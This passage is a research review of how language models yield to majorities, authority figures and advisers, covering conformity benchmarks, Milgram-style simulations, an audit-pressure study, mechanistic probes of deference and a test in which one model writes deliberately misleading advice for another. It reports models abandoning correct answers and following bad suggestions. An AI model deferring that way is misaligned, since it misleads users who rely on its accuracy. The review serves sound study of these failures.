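A base model continues patterns in its prompt. After five lines that end in B, a sixth B is likely whether or not the majority influences the speaker in the dialogue. Zhu and colleagues found that conformity dropped when they replaced the separate lines with one sentence in which an organiser reported that everyone had chosen B. The size of the majority had not changed, so part of the original effect probably came from the repeated letter.

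Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a larger benchmark called BenchForm, with 3,299 reasoning questions and six scripted agents that answer before the model does. They tested 11 models. When all six agents gave a wrong answer, the largest models of five series got wrong between 10.0% and 39.7% of the questions they had answered correctly alone, with an average of 23.5%. These figures include wrong answers that no agent gave. The average rose to 31.3% when the agents had been right in earlier rounds.

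The highest average, 47.2%, came from a condition in which the agents had been wrong earlier and now gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues report this as a conformity rate, although the models abandoned an answer that the group shared. The result is better evidence of distrust, or of confusion after a page of wrong answers, than of conformity.

### What a majority can and cannot change

In most of these studies, a model answers hundreds of questions once each. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, instead asked a small number of questions hundreds of times to measure how often a model gives each answer before and after it sees a group's answers. They tested six current models: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon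 from Google. The models completed sentences like those in American college entrance tests. The researchers chose this task because they reasoned that supplying a missing word is as natural for a language model as comparing lines is for a person.

Each model first filled in the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times. The words it wrote at least 5% of the time counted as its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that fit the blank but that the tested model had never written there. Some were close in meaning to the tested model's most frequent word, some shared part of its meaning, and some had a very different or opposite meaning.

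The multiple-choice test that followed offered two of these words and two fillers. The model answered 100 times alone, then 100 times after seeing the answers of one, two, five or ten "participants", who all picked whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often by itself. If the model chose that word in $k_0$ of $N_0$ valid trials alone and in $k_n$ of $N_n$ trials with $n$ participants, the conformity shift is

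$$\Delta_n = \frac{k_n}{N_n} - \frac{k_0}{N_0}.$$

The table shows the average shift with ten participants. The last column shows the number of questions with a statistically significant shift toward the group for at least one group size.

| Words offered | Average shift, in points | Questions with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite and another preferred word | 49 | 31 of 36 |
| Favourite and an unused word close in meaning | 30 | 38 of 60 |
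| Favourite and an unused word partly similar in meaning | 24 | 28 of 60 |
| Favourite and an unused word far in meaning | 0 | 0 of 60 |

For two preferred words, a single participant moved the answers by 22 points on average. The shifts grew until there were five participants and changed by less than 3 points after that. With ten participants, the average shift between preferred words was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 but 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

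One sentence was about how a student called Anna felt when she saw trigonometry problems in an exam. GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" when it answered alone, but it chose "anxiety" in 66% of trials after two participants had chosen it, 96% after five, and 68% after ten. It never chose "excitement", regardless of the number of participants. A group could also make a model less likely to choose the group's word. One model, describing an art gallery with few visitors, chose "deserted" over "empty" 43% of the time alone but only 2% of the time after five participants had all chosen "deserted".

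Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call a shift toward a preferred word informational influence, and a shift toward a word the model had never written closer to normative influence. They do not claim that models experience social pressure. The second label still seems wrong, because the prompt gives the model no audience and "anxiety" is a good word for Anna's feeling. A student who heard that five others had picked it might reasonably conclude that the person who set the question had that word in mind.

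Asch's confederates named lines that were visibly wrong. The closest equivalent in this experiment is a word such as "excitement", and no model shifted toward such words by more than 2 points on average. By that comparison, current models conform less than Asch's participants did. They yield when the group's answer is defensible, as the evidence-weighing calculation predicts.

Results on questions with a single right answer are less reassuring, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 of these models, released between 2023 and 2026. Four unanimous peers reversed 22.8% of a model's correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They reversed 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, where the model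 must recall a fact without answer options. In 84% to 89% of the reversals, the model switched to the exact answer the peers had given, so it was not just getting confused.

Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, and it is sensible to give up a guess when peers disagree. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that the model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Four peers still reversed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. This filter also excludes answers that were not guesses but that the model changed after one peer disagreed, so the true reversal rates for such answers may well be higher.

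A model's accuracy predicted its conformity much better than its size did. On MMLU, conformity rates ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across models. More accurate models conformed less, with a correlation of −0.64, while the number of active parameters made no difference. Across the 57 exam subjects, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92. Weng and colleagues had reported that larger models were more independent, but this may be entirely because larger models are often more accurate. Models also conformed more often when the answer was a number or a date than when it was a person's name.

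The studies disagree on whether models conform more to confident peers. Zhu and colleagues found that they do, but Hussain and Nielbo found that they conform less. In the latter study, the conformity rate on MMLU was 22.8% when peers simply stated their answer, 18.6% when they stated it confidently, and 24.9% when they gave a brief reason. The earlier study, by Zhu and colleagues, used smaller and older models, which may explain the difference. Preschoolers slightly favoured a confident speaker when they knew nothing else about the speakers, so the newer result looks less like children's behaviour.

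### When the majority is right

A model that never follows a group can't learn from it when the group is right. A fair test therefore has to include groups that give correct answers and measure how often they lead the model to correct its mistakes.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested conformity in four fairly small open-weight models with 2,500 questions. Each model answered once, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were split, and this rose only to 51.5% when all six gave the right answer. Qu and colleagues conclude that it is easier to mislead a model than to correct it, but they caution that questions a model first got wrong are probably harder and that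 the peers offered no explanation that might have helped the model.

The split group creates another problem because it already favored the right answer. Three of its members gave that answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Going from three right answers to six is therefore a smaller change than going from three right answers to six identical wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, adopted the unanimous answer almost every time, whether the group was right (98.2%) or wrong (95.5%). But the split group had already corrected 55.6% of the model's mistakes, so the measured benefit of a right majority was less than half the measured harm of a wrong one.

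In the other three models, though, wrong majorities changed the model's answer more often than right ones. Gemma 2 9B switched away from 18.4% of its right answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. If models simply weighed evidence, the reverse should happen, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong and so should change those answers more readily. But some wrong answers may be misconceptions held with high confidence, and the experiment cannot separate these from errors caused by a lack of knowledge.

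Hussain and Nielbo also measured both directions. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when the group is wrong, and Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it changes to the group's answer when the group is right. They then tried six changes to the prompt that might reduce conformity, five of which asked for an immediate answer. One of these five, Reflection, raised Resistance by 7.9 points on MMLU but lowered Receptivity by 15.3 points. The other four produced a similar trade-off. On each set of questions, the results for these five prompts and the unmodified one lay close to a single line, with Receptivity falling as Resistance rose.

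Telling a model to be more independent therefore made it less likely to follow the group, but no better at distinguishing right groups from wrong ones. The exception was asking it to work through the problem before answering, which raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6 on MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it raised one measure but lowered the other, presumably because reasoning does little to help a model check a fact it cannot recall or a derivation it cannot carry out. The results fit a crude form of informational influence, in which a model treats the group's agreement as evidence unless it has knowledge or reasoning of its own to compare it with.

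### Votes that colleagues can see

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests for normative influence by varying the audience. The prompt describes a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It names the model "agent_00", assigns it a private preference for one fruit, and says that the model informally asked a few others, who all preferred the other fruit. The model then votes. Neither fruit is correct, and the others know nothing special about the room, so their opinions are weak evidence.

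Bito and colleagues varied one sentence in the prompt to make the ballot either secret or named and visible to the whole group. In further versions of the named ballot, the prompt stated that the vote would or would not count in a performance review, or that the others were either regular colleagues or strangers whom agent_00 would not work with again. For comparison, they tested informational influence by stating that the others had, or had not, seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting.

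When four others voted against them, four of the six models changed their vote more often if the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot, but it conformed much more when the vote counted in a performance review. The review raised conformity in five models. The prospect of working together again raised it in four, while Llama 3.1 70B had already reached 100% with the named ballot alone and could not go higher. Only Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of the changes, including being told that the others had seen the room. The researchers generated 120 votes for each condition, but for three of the models they set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. The 120 votes from each of those models therefore carry much less information than votes from 120 separate people would.

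These results probably do not show a wish for acceptance. The model has no preference between the fruits until the prompt assigns it one, and it has no colleagues or career outside the story. It is playing a person described in the prompt, so the experiment is designed to measure simulation. The wording also hints at an outcome, since writers seldom mention a performance review unless it will matter. In workplace stories, an employee who learns that a trivial vote will count in the review usually goes along with the team. A model that has learned such stories could continue this one in the same way without wanting anything.

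People also learn from experience how employees behave before a review, so a familiar script does not prove there is no motive. It would help to run a test without the workplace story, modelled on Haun and Tomasello's comparison of public and private answers. The model would be given no name, assigned preference or job. It would get a question it reliably answers correctly and be told that the other respondents will or will not see its answer. If it gave up the right answer more often when told the others would see it, the workplace script would be a less convincing explanation.

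Bito and colleagues also added a history of past meetings in which others had repeatedly backed one speaker, whose proposals had won. Four of the six models followed this speaker more than an unknown one, as someone with a prestige bias would. In another version, the influential speaker had worn a green shirt, and a different speaker now wore one too. Three models followed the speaker in green more than one in yellow, one did the opposite, and two never followed either. These results are too mixed to support a firm conclusion, and mentioning shirt colour in a prompt about a meeting on fruit again suggests to the model that the colour matters.

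The most unusual part of the study looks inside Llama 3.1 70B. A model of this kind processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents the text so far. For each layer $l$, Bito and colleagues took the vector just before the model began its reply and subtracted the value without an added condition from the value with it:

$$\Delta h_l = h_l^{\text{with}} - h_l^{\text{without}}.$$

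They calculated one such difference for the named ballot and another for the others' knowledge of the room. They compared the directions of the two differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below zero up to roughly the 25th layer and rose rapidly in the last five. They suggest that the model represents normative and informational conformity differently in its early layers, even though both lead to the same vote.

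That conclusion goes beyond the measurement. The vectors capture the effects of two different sentences added in different parts of the prompt, and any two such sentences would probably produce different vectors. A third sentence with no bearing on conformity, such as one about the weather, would be a useful control. The replies also had to begin with fixed formatting characters, so the vectors come from before the model outputs the name of a fruit. The analysis shows that the model distinguishes a public vote from a well-informed colleague, which it would need to do to process the prompt correctly.

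### Insiders, outsiders and allies

People also respond to who is in the majority. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and others, conformity to an obviously wrong answer rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when it belonged to an opposing one. Soffer and colleagues based their study on this experiment. They tested 12 post-trained open-weight models of between 3 and 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and Asch's line test, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly alone.

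Seven scripted participants then agreed on a wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the prompt didn't mention groups. This is well below the rates in some of the other studies, which mainly shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions and models. The researchers then added a sentence that assigned the model to a group and labelled each participant as a member or an outsider. The groups were based on an arbitrary colour, on whether a participant was an AI assistant or a human, or on whether it belonged to the model's own family or was a GPT model. On average, conformity rose to 16.7% when the majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when the majority were outsiders.

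A model assigned to Group Blue adopted the others' wrong answer 16.4% of the time if they were also Blue and 4.2% if they were Green, and swapping the colours gave nearly the same result. The label contains no information about accuracy, so a model that only weighed evidence would ignore it. Of the results on majorities, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that models follow others only because the others are often right. But arbitrary groups are a classic subject in psychology, and many experiments have found that people favour the group they have just joined. A model could have learned the pattern from descriptions of those experiments.

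Soffer and colleagues think that the bias comes from text and that training models to please people cannot be the main cause. They argue that a model trained to please should follow humans most, whereas the largest increase, to 17.4%, came with a majority of fellow AI assistants. But humans were the only outsiders whose majority the models did not significantly discount, at 11.8%, and the researchers acknowledge that post-training might explain this. They tested no base models, so they could not separate the effect of text from that of post-training.

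Having an ally reduced conformity among Asch's participants but had little effect on the models. Without group labels, average conformity stayed about the same, at 14.1%, when one of the seven answers was right. The researchers then increased the number of allies.

| Right answers among the seven | Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Medium models (7 to 14 billion) | Large models (27 billion and over) |
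|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Large models conformed a little less with each added ally. Small and medium models conformed slightly more with the first ally, and mostly gave up the wrong answer only when its majority was lost or nearly lost. Hussain and Nielbo, however, found that a lone dissenter lowered conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU. Their models all had at least 14 billion parameters, so the two studies may agree more than they seem to. Even so, the dissenter removed only about a third of the conformity, far less than in Asch's experiment. Neither study found that breaking unanimity had the especially large effect that makes Asch's result look social.

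An ally from outside the model's group could even increase conformity. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the one participant who gave the right answer was an outsider, conformity rose to 21.4%. When the majority were outsiders and the ally was an insider, it fell to 5.2%. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the contrast draws attention to the boundary between the groups. The models used the right answer less as evidence than as a sign of which group was which.

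Most of this faded when the models explained their reasoning before answering. Conformity without group labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. It averaged 8.1% with insider majorities and 5.6% with outsider majorities, and neither differed significantly from 6.7%, although a small effect of the colours remained. Soffer and colleagues suggest that a habit picked up from text is easier to override than an evolved drive. Their data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that reasoning helps models solve the problems and that models conform less on problems they can solve. People in Asch's experiment could already see the right answer, so more thought would have helped them less.

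### Copying the majority more than in proportion

Disproportionate copying of the majority, which researchers in cultural evolution call conformist transmission, is a narrower tendency than yielding to a group. Let $p$ be the share of a population that does something in one way, and $p'$ the share after the next round of learning. A standard formula is

$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $D$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. If $D$ is 0, learners copy in proportion and the share stays the same. If 70% of people do something and $D$ is 0.5, the next share is $0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.70 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.742$. The minority shrinks from 30% to 25.8%, and over many rounds it disappears.

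*Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020) describes a related rule for how new behaviour spreads through a network of animals or people. The rule raises the number of neighbours with the behaviour and the number without it to a power $f$ before comparing them. With $f = 1$, learners copy each group in proportion to its size, and any larger value gives the majority extra weight. For a group divided 70 to 30, an $f$ of about 1.25 has the same effect as a $D$ of 0.5.

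Asch's design cannot detect this bias because when the group is unanimous, $p$ is 1 and the added term is zero for any value of $D$. A learner who copied one confederate at random would give the group's answer every time, and so would a learner with a strong preference for majorities. Yielding to a unanimous group is therefore evidence that others influence the learner, but not of how the learner responds to a divided group.

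No published experiment on language models appears to have estimated $D$ or $f$. The closest evidence comes from Soffer and colleagues' study, which varied the number of allies. The small models' conformity fell most steeply as the wrong answer went from four supporters out of seven to three. Bito and colleagues also describe work by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert in which models' opinions changed little at first as the share of dissenting peers grew, then switched rapidly. Conformist transmission predicts this S-shaped curve. But the models in Soffer and colleagues' study already knew the right answer, which kept conformity far below the wrong majority's share throughout. Always taking a model's most probable answer, as that study did, can also make a curve steeper, as can weighing independent opinions correctly.

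The distinction matters for whole populations because proportional copying preserves minority habits on average, while conformist copying eliminates them. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) have already found herding among agents that see running totals of earlier choices. A direct test would need a question on which the model has no opinion, such as which of two invented words names an invented fruit. The researchers would split ten participants in every proportion from five against five to ten against none, and sample the model's answer hundreds of times for each split, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did with unanimous groups. The prompt would also have to state that every participant had guessed by tossing a coin, which would make the votes worthless as evidence. If the model still chose the majority's word at a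 rate higher than the majority's share of the group, weighing evidence could not explain it.

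## Experiments on deference to authority, expertise and track record

One person can influence someone's answer as much as a crowd can, and for different reasons. A soldier may follow an order he thinks is stupid, a patient believes a doctor because of the doctor's diploma, and a gardener trusts a neighbour whose frost warnings have been right all spring. A learner who obeys whoever is in charge is not necessarily good at judging who is right.

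Research on children's selective trust is mostly about track records. Most experiments with language models instead attribute a wrong answer to someone with a title and measure how often the model adopts that answer.

### Obeying an order

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he called a study of memory and learning. Each volunteer acted as a teacher and had to give a learner in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a panel that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was working for Milgram. At about 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and then stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and continue. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of the 40 teachers continued to the last switch.

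Psychologists usually treat this as normative influence, because the order gave the teachers no evidence that shocking a silent man was right. There may also have been some informational influence, since a teacher could have reasoned that a scientist at a respected university would not let anyone come to harm.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) turned Milgram's obedience experiment into a story for GPT models to complete. A program wrote the fixed parts, such as the voltage and the learner's reaction, and the model wrote what the teacher did next. In one story, a teacher named Ms. Wagner asks the experimenter for guidance at 315 volts and then pushes the red stop button. The researchers could simulate as many teachers as they wanted by changing the title and surname. Larger models produced results closer to those of human participants,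 and the largest reproduced Milgram's finding.

The models had very probably read about Milgram's experiments, so Aher and colleagues also wrote a new scenario of destructive obedience. The new details prevent a model from reciting memorised voltages, but it can still apply Milgram's general finding that people obey more than expected. Both versions also explicitly prompt the model for a record of what a named person did, so they measure how it simulates people.

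A later replication shows that such a simulation can differ considerably from real people. In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) used lists of adjectives to give the teacher a personality, and ran the story 50 times per personality with GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. With no personality in the prompt, DeepSeek V3 behaved much like Milgram's volunteers and rarely quit before the learner pounded on the wall, while the other two models began to quit earlier. A 2015 study that they cite found that agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks, but in the models agreeable teachers quit sooner and conscientiousness made no significant difference. All of GPT-4o's most agreeable teachers stopped before the pounding began.

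The likely reason is that the models took "agreeable" to mean kind. In Milgram's laboratory, an agreeable person also had to get along with the experimenter, who wanted the shocks to continue. Zakazov and colleagues noticed that the trait worked as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. They also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out because it kept apologising and declining to pretend. Those refusals may be better evidence of a disposition than anything the fictional teachers did, since the model refused despite being prompted to play a role.

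### An auditor under pressure

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), Wang used a less famous situation and much newer models. The model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for costs such as unpaid customer bills. In one case, management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team's method gave about $1.95 million. In a second message, Wang then told the model that someone considered its estimate too high or too low, and asked it to reconsider without giving a reason. The critic was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO).

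The table shows how much further each critic moved the estimate than a neutral request for confirmation did, for six of the twelve model settings. Values are percentages of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's.

| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
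| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 66.9 | 32.4 | 56.5 |

None of the figures for Astra or Sol is statistically significant, and for Opus and Sonnet only the partner's is. Sonnet comes closest to deferring to rank, since it moved for the partner, its superior, but hardly at all for an equal. Human auditors behaved similarly in a classic experiment that Wang describes. An instruction from a superior made them more willing to sign off on a misstated balance, but pressure from peers did not. Most of the other models distinguished less sharply between ranks.

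The GPT-6 models and Opus raised their estimates when a critic called them too low, but almost never lowered them when a critic called them too high. This is evidence against simple obedience, which would have led these models to follow the critic in both directions. Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma did follow the critic in both directions in most trials.

The CFO had the least success. When he called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it. A reasonable auditor would do the same. A finance chief usually prefers a smaller reserve because it makes profits look better, so his complaint is little evidence, since he is likely to make it whether or not the estimate is right. A complaint that the reserve is too small deserves more attention because it goes against his own interest. Gemma with reasoning accepted that kind of complaint every time. Wang found that a critic's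 stake in the outcome mattered more than whether the critic belonged to the firm, which fits informational influence better than loyalty to colleagues.

Some messages included an implicit bribe, in which the partner mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion or the CFO mentioned a job opening at the client. Compared with a filler sentence of the same length about meetings and schedules, these hints reduced movement toward the critic by 5.8 points on average and raised by 59 percentage points the share of replies that named a threat to independence. In Bito and colleagues' fruit vote, by contrast, a performance review made most models conform more.

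The two results are consistent if each model is playing the role in its prompt. Office workers in stories tend to give in when they have a review coming up. Auditors have a professional code that lists a job offer from a client as a threat to their independence, and that code is in the models' training data. Neither result shows much about how a model would behave if its prompt didn't give it a career.

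### What the word "expert" is worth

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave models the same advice and changed only who it came from. They asked four post-trained models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. Each prompt also included an answer, attributed to one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models. That answer was right half the time.

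Without advice, the four models tested got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models gave it too in 36.5% of cases, compared with 16.0% when the answer came from nine other language models. Friends had about the same effect as the other language models, so only the experts had much influence. On the moral questions, the rates were 63.9% for experts and 38.7% for language models, but the tested models were also less accurate on these questions without advice.

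Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far the advice moved the log-odds of Llama 3.3 70B's answer, which allows a rough check of whether the model trusted experts too much. By Bayes' rule, nine independent informants who are each right with probability $r$ should shift the log-odds by $9\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. Setting this equal to the measured shift and solving for $r$ gives how accurate each informant would have to be for that shift to be correct.

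| Who gave the nine wrong answers | Measured shift in log-odds | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.97 | 71% |
| Other language models | 3.70 | 60% |
| Friends | 2.31 | 56% |

An expert who can read a short passage should get more than 71% of these questions right, so Llama did not give experts too much weight, provided that they had answered independently. It probably gave the other language models too little weight, since Llama and the three other models all scored close to 90% on the same questions. The answers in the experiment carried no information on average, but the prompt didn't include this information, so a model could rely only on the usual meaning of the word "expert".

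A second experiment showed models a disagreement between one human and one language model. When models changed their answer to a reading question, they sided with the human 91% of the time if the human was an expert, but only 40% of the time if the human was a friend. The models therefore showed no parallel to children's trust in familiar people, but this was hardly a fair test, because the friends were the user's and the models had no history with them.

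*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested how models respond to hints from people of different rank. It gave 11 models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." For medicine, the ranks rose from first-year student to third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. An eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right without a hint. A correct hint from the physician raised its accuracy by 38.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 35.6. A wrong hint from the first-year student lowered it by only 1.9 points.

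In the results, the same model also lost 12.7 points when the first-year student was *right*, a change that Mammen and colleagues describe in their text as near zero. Llama 3.1 8B shows similar losses on other questions. A model that gave a beginner's opinion little weight would still gain a little from a correct one. These models seem to have moved away from the student's answer, as if a beginner's choice were evidence against that answer. That would be a real bias about status, because even a weak student is right more often than chance.

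The claim that influence rises with rank needs qualification. Qwen 2.5 14B gained more from a high-school student's correct hint than from an undergraduate's. Its accuracy on the algebra questions *rose* by 11 to 19 points after wrong hints, so the baseline must have understated its ability. Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the models write anything first. This left the 11 models between 18% and 36% correct on algebra questions with up to five options, not far above guessing, and deferring to a professor is reasonable when one is guessing. The "reasoning models" also had no chance to reason, so their results provide little evidence about whether reasoning protects against the influence of authority.

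How much weight a model should give a source also depends on the model's own ability. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in nine models, that a source of fixed reliability could help a model where it was weak and harm it where it was strong. No model's best policy depended on the source alone. A study that counts every shift towards a professor's view as bias will therefore fail to distinguish reasonable deference from undue deference.

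An effect of wording can also be mistaken for an effect of authority. Earlier studies that Wang reviews had conflicting results: an endorsement from a "verified source" overturned most of a model's correct answers, while a user's claim to be an expert had a negligible effect. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) used a scale that runs from "One source suggests the answer might be X" to "According to the verified source, it is X". Those sentences differ in both confidence and authority. For a closer comparison, the paper also quoted the same claim word for word and changed only whether it was attributed to a verified expert source or to the user. This still changes both who is speaking and their stated expertise, since the user has none.

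How much authority people and models grant a scientist depends on the subject. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, borrowed an experiment in which more than 10,000 people in 24 countries rated grand-sounding but empty statements about the cosmos. In Guan's sample of the participants, the same kind of statement scored 4.34 out of 7 when it came from a scientist and 3.69 when it came from a spiritual guru. Six models mostly found the guru more credible. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most of the models found the scientist more credible.

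The models matched speakers to topics more strictly than people did. Human participants gave the scientist credit outside his field and the models did not, which counts against the idea that models have simply adopted human prestige bias. The models' behavior seems to reflect a pattern in text, where most claims about cosmic guidance come from gurus. However, the experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is.

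### Looking inside a model that defers

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) examines the internals of three models with eight or nine billion parameters to test whether a model that abandons a right answer when a physician disagrees has lost the answer or still encodes it but doesn't output it. The experiments used the same medical ladder and only questions that each model could answer correctly without a hint. After a wrong hint from the physician, accuracy was 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. A first-year student's hint had far less effect. The paper compares the physician results with a baseline of about 60%, which seems to be the score on all questions; for the selected questions, the baseline should be 100%.

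The study's main tool, the logit lens, converts the vector after each layer into probabilities for the next token, as though the model stopped there. The hint made little difference up to a certain layer, after which the physician's answer became more probable than the correct one and remained so. This crossover came at layer 17 in Llama (about halfway through the model), layer 28 in Gemma and layer 29 in Qwen. In Gemma, hints from people of lower rank produced no crossover.

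Joswin and colleagues then used prompts without a hint to train probes, small classifiers that predict the correct letter from a model's internal vectors. In late layers of Gemma, the probes were right more than 90% of the time. On questions where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer, they were right about 5% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the right answer.

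A simpler reading is that the probe may have learned to detect the letter the model is about to output, not the correct letter. The two are the same whenever the model is about to answer correctly, so a probe trained on such cases could have learned either. If it detects the coming output, it will fail on every question where the output changed, even if the model still has the information needed to answer correctly. One of the paper's examples points this way, because the medical knowledge was still available when the model answered wrongly. Asked to reason aloud about a diabetic patient, Gemma worked out all four laboratory values correctly despite the physician's wrong hint, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted those values.

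For each question, they also recorded how the physician's hint changed the model's vector, and added that difference to a run without a hint. The model then switched to the letter the physician had endorsed in 63% to 82% of cases. Adding the average difference over all questions did so in at most 7% of cases, and the researchers infer that models have no general "trust this more" signal. But the physician endorsed A on some questions and C on others, so averaging would largely cancel out the effects specific to each letter. Separate averages for each letter would be a better test. Mammen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, reported that an average difference can reduce deference to misleading experts. They computed theirs from the contrast between answers written in a professor's style and in a high-school student's, with no titles.

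### Learning who has been right

A person's title can indicate a good track record, but the record itself is better evidence. Guan tested whether models use track records, using a design that drew heavily on research on children. Two people in an invented village, Oren and Teo, forecast each week which of two things the river will do. The prompt includes a log of 20 weeks in which one of them was right 18 times and the other 10. The model then rates, from 0 to 100, how likely a new claim is to be true when one or the other endorses it. Guan swapped the names between the two records so that a bias toward one name could not explain the result.

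All six models used the log, choosing to consult the better forecaster in 96% to 100% of trials. Even seven-year-olds choose whom to ask less reliably, but the models had an easier task because they could see the log throughout, while the children had to remember who had said what. Guan's models still made some errors in reading the log. GPT-5 put the better forecaster's score at 14.25 out of 20 on average.

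The models were somewhat more hesitant to believe a forecaster than to consult one, as the seven-year-olds had been. Someone who is right in 10 of 20 yes-or-no forecasts does no better than chance, while someone who is right in 18 of 20 deserves about 90% confidence. If the two outcomes are otherwise equally likely, confidence in a new forecast should therefore be about 40 percentage points higher when it comes from the better forecaster. Most of the models gave the track record less weight than that. The measured increases were 41 points for Qwen3.5 27B, 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 29 for DeepSeek V3, 19 for GPT-5 and 16 for Llama 3.3 70B.

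Guan also tested whether a good record of river forecasts carried over to other subjects. Oren and Teo explained village events, such as a recurring fever, by natural causes like the state of the goat pens or by spirits of the burial ground. Five of the models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 extra points on natural causes, but almost none on spirits. Llama gave the better forecaster little advantage on anything except new river forecasts.

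Part of this gap could be a floor effect, because the models considered the spirits so unlikely that no endorsement would have helped. In another version, the models answered as a lifelong resident of a village where spirits exist. The gap remained for four of the five models, but Qwen now trusted the better forecaster as much on spirits as on goat pens. Children also limit their trust in experts to the experts' own domain, according to research by Koenig and Jaswal that Guan cites. These results do not show a general halo effect around successful people.

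### Advice without a record

Outside the laboratory, a record of an adviser's past advice is seldom available. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in which bad advice has consequences: finding a safe download among infected websites, choosing the best deal in listings that include a scam, and choosing which of four code changes would repair a security hole. Another model, GPT-5, had access to the best choice and wrote suggestions under instructions either to help or to mislead. The model doing the task could not see these instructions.

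The models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on their own. Misleading advice lowered the solve rate by 40.6 points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. At those averages, following advice raises the overall solve rate only if more than about two-thirds of advisers are honest. Most of the advice that people put in a prompt probably is honest, so some initial trust is reasonable. But the models often followed bad suggestions even though they could tell them from good ones. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, they gave bad suggestions −0.47 and good ones 0.54.

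Robinson and colleagues suspect that training on human approval made the models naively trusting, although they tested no model without that training. They also built a remedy that works like a track record. Their software asks the model, in separate prompts, what it would do without advice and how good the suggested action looks. It uses that rating, $v$, to update an estimate $\lambda$ of how useful the adviser is:

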